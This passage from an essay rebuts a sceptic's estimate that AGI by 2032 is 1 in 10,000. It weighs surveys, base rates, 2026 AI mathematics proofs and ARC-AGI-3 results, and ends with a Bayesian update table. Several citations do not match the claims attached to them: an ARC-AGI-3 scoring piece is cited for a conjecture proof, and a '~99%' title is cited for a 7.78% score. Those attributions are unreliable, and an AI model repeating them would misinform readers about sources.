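Byrnes answered that this supported a much weaker claim than hers. He agreed that a new method might well take longer than seven years, but said she needed a reason to think it would hardly ever take less. She said her reason was "just an intuition from observing progress in AI", and offered some comparisons. About 41 years passed between backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, and AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom. The first theory of neural networks came 73 years before AlphaGo beat the Go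 champion Lee Sedol. LeCun, who published his own plan for human-level AI in 2022, has said it will take at least a decade and probably much more. She also mentioned Sutton, but Byrnes pointed out that Sutton gives a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, which was hardly evidence for her side.

Byrnes added that Wilbur Wright once thought flight was 50 years away, then flew two years later. He also suggested that somebody might have discovered the right method ten years ago without anyone noticing. Bouchard replied, "Yeah, maybe. Who knows?"

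This was honest, but it does not support odds of 1 in 10,000. If we knew only that two earlier methods had each taken more than seven years, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 4 chance of taking less. It would take 9,998 such cases to bring that chance down to 1 in 10,000. Even if there is only a 10% chance that the right method already exists, and only a 10% chance that such a method would reach AGI by 2032, the chance of AGI by then is 1%, which is 100 times her estimate.

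She made a similar concession about video in a footnote to her November post. Her point, she explained, was that nobody knows when a solution will come, not that one within seven years was extremely unlikely. She added that she would not have written the post if people had just said they had no idea when AGI would arrive. But someone with no idea when AGI will arrive cannot be 99.99% sure that it won't arrive by 2032.

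### Expert opinion and the computing power AGI needs

David Mathers, who works at the Forecasting Research Institute and took its survey as a superforecaster, thought Bouchard's odds were too extreme, even though Mathers was a sceptic himself. Bouchard had said the institute's "rapid" scenario for 2030 was less likely than John F. Kennedy turning out to be alive. Mathers gave it a 2% or 3% chance and guessed that AGI was about 25 years away.

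Mathers told her that the median expert had given the scenario 23%, and that simply hearing this should make her less certain. She refused to change her mind before reading the survey. When she found it the next day, she noticed that the question had not asked for a probability. She also objected that only about 45% of the experts had technical expertise in AI, and that 28% of the respondents had ties to effective altruism, though the institute had reduced their weight to 12%.

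She worried more broadly that people who repeatedly revise their forecasts after hearing one another's can end up far from where they started without any new evidence. She recalled reading about people in the San Francisco Bay Area who sat in a circle and told each other ever earlier dates for AGI. This risk is a good reason to count a survey as fewer independent opinions than it has respondents, but it applies equally to the AAAI survey of doubters, which Bouchard had cited in October. Treating a survey as weak evidence also doesn't make her own premises more reliable.

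Mathers also disputed Bouchard's claim that physical limits ruled AGI out. A limit on computing power rules out AGI only if AGI needs more than the limit allows, and nobody knows how much it needs, with today's methods or with those of 2029. He added that much recent progress had come from better algorithms, and that algorithms could keep improving after scaling slowed. Bouchard had suggested that reaching AGI by scaling RL training might take the energy of whole galaxies. In her reply to Mathers, she said this was only an illustration of exponential growth and not a view she held strongly.

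She had also misread Ord's estimate that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million-fold increase. She described the result of that increase as a modest gain that users might not even notice. On his figures, half such a jump would take a thousandfold increase.

### Whether anyone can settle the bet

Bouchard did not want to spend long on the number. She compared the discussion to two people arguing over the probability that there is peanut butter in the cupboard when they could open it and look. She said her figures were attempts to put an intuition into numbers, and that for starting a discussion it hardly mattered whether she said 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

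She was right that checking the premises is more useful than exchanging probability estimates. But the probability matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on preparing for AGI, and two small probabilities can be very far apart. Raising a credence from one in a million to 1% takes slightly more evidence than raising it from 1% to 99%.

She also doubted that anyone could ever settle the disagreement. If AI had made only modest progress by January 2031, people could still argue over whether 97% or 98% confidence that the rapid scenario would not happen had been wiser than 99.99%. That outcome would be weak evidence, favouring someone at 99.99% over someone at 97.5% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. No single result could therefore show that Bouchard's odds were right, although one could show that they were badly wrong, because the ratio would be 250 the other way if the scenario did happen.

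Even then, people would have to agree on what had happened. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the company's GPT-6 Astra model as AGI, and Marcus (2026) challenged that claim in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. The premises are easier to check, and a year of new results bears on them.

### New ideas in mathematics

The premise that language models produce no new ideas is false. Bouchard had doubted that a model would produce one even with a million times more data and computing power. In the discussion of her October post, she said that reading the mathematical literature and coming up with new proofs would count, but that the examples people had shown her looked more like literature searches.

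In 2026 models produced such proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an August note, counts three problems from famous lists that people had solved with AI that year, including the Jacobian conjecture. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported.

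The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how to arrange points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly the same distance apart. He thought that one known arrangement was essentially the best, but an AI company's internal model found a better one. *Dumbo Could Already Fly* notes that the model succeeded by going in the opposite direction from the one people expected, and that some blame Erdős's authority for misleading mathematicians. A literature search would probably have been misleading too, so it is harder for a sceptic to suggest that this proof only recombines known techniques.

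All these examples come from mathematics, where experts or computers can check an answer. They do not show that models can have equally good ideas in biology or economics, where testing an idea may take years. But Bouchard said there was not one example in any field, so examples from mathematics alone are enough to refute her claim.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

Bouchard dismissed most benchmarks, with the possible exception of the ARC-AGI tests. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver uses a few examples to work out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. In October 2025 she noted that people could solve these puzzles almost perfectly, while the best AI systems scored under 30%. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which also found that AI reasoning still depended on how much relevant knowledge a model had.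 A year later the winner scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

Contest entries are built for the test, so their scores can overstate how well an ordinary model generalises. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87% on the public leaderboard. Several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another inspects and revises their answers. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component.

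ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a test Bouchard herself proposed. In October 2025 she said models were sure to fail at tasks such as playing a video game they had never seen. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into a simple turn-based game without telling it the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of moves it makes with the number people needed on their first attempt. The best verified score for a leading model rose from 0.51% when the test came out in March 2026 to 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

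In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software, which let it carry forward only the notes it saved. With software that also preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

This is strong evidence against the premise that AI cannot adapt from a few examples, at least in simple games. It does not show that models now learn as efficiently as people overall, because Astra had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. That inefficiency may matter less for automating work than Bouchard supposed, because a developer can pay for the training once and the model can then adapt quickly to each new task. Marcus called the result impressive but said nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and he expected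 many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

### What still stands

Ord's limit on RL training still holds as originally stated, since a million-fold increase remains unaffordable, but models have improved a great deal without one. Bouchard also warned that inference scaling would become unwieldy because developers pay for it with every query. That is often true, but on ARC-AGI-3 more reasoning made Astra cheaper to run. With the standard software, the test cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at maximum effort, because the model needed fewer moves.

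Continual learning remains unsolved. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), Bouchard explained that a model stops learning when its training ends, whereas people keep learning. Frieder's agents work around this in ARC-AGI-3 by writing down confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Their files carry over when a game gets too long for the model to process at once, but playing the test games does not change the model. Such records can help a lot, and OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting it keep its reasoning between moves and condense long histories. But these records may still be a poor substitute for what an employee learns in months on the job.

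The premise about video is not clearly false either. The commenter Ben West disputed Bouchard's claim that language models had made no progress on problems like this. He offered to bet that a panel of judges would find clips from a 2025 video model more realistic than clips from a 2023 one. He would probably have won, but a model can make realistic clips without learning as much from video as language models learn from text.

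It is less clear that AGI needs to learn from video in this way. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 79 on a new test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world. The test is only a preview, and the company is adding harder tasks.

Data are still missing for many skills, including psychotherapy. How much this matters depends on how many examples a model needs, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that it sometimes needs very few. Bouchard had also predicted that models would not improve rapidly at agentic tasks, in which they take actions such as using a computer, because there was no large collection of examples, but METR's time horizons have since risen more than tenfold.

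The best current evidence for her side comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. By Bouchard's definition, AGI had clearly not arrived by December 2026.

### How far the failed premises should move the odds

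Because two premises fail, Bouchard's whole account of language models is more likely to be mistaken. This doesn't make AGI by 2032 likely, since a conclusion can be true even if some of the arguments for it are wrong. The formula for flawed arguments can convert the higher probability of a mistaken account into a new estimate.

Suppose that the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 is 1 in 10,000 if her account is right and 10% if it is wrong. Suppose also that the results of 2026 were ten times as probable if her account is wrong as if it is right. A factor of ten is cautious, given how firmly she had ruled out some of those results. It covers the mathematics and the games together because they are not independent.

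| Chance beforehand that her account is wrong | Chance of AGI by the end of 2032, before the results | Chance after the results |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 29 |
| 1% | 1 in 910 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 920 |

The top row best matches what Bouchard said. In October 2025 she said she was more than 95% confident in her figure, which leaves up to a 5% chance that it was wrong. She later decided that a single probability should cover all her doubts. Even in the top row, AGI by 2032 is unlikely. Its probability is about 3%, which is close to what Mathers gave the rapid scenario in 2025 and about 350 times Bouchard's figure. The time that has passed without AGI should lower the estimate a little.

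People who expected more from language models have less reason to change their minds. Someone who already thought the models would soon prove important theorems without becoming AGI might consider the results only twice as probable if AGI is near as if it is not. The odds would then double, for example from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 100.

In a later comment, Bouchard herself put AGI at "much less than 0.01% likely in the next decade", a lower probability over a longer period. She posted the comment before Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and gave the unsolved research problems as her main reason. Of those, continual learning may now be the most important to watch. A model that learned an unfamiliar job over several months, as a new employee does, would be much stronger evidence that AGI was near than another mathematical proof.
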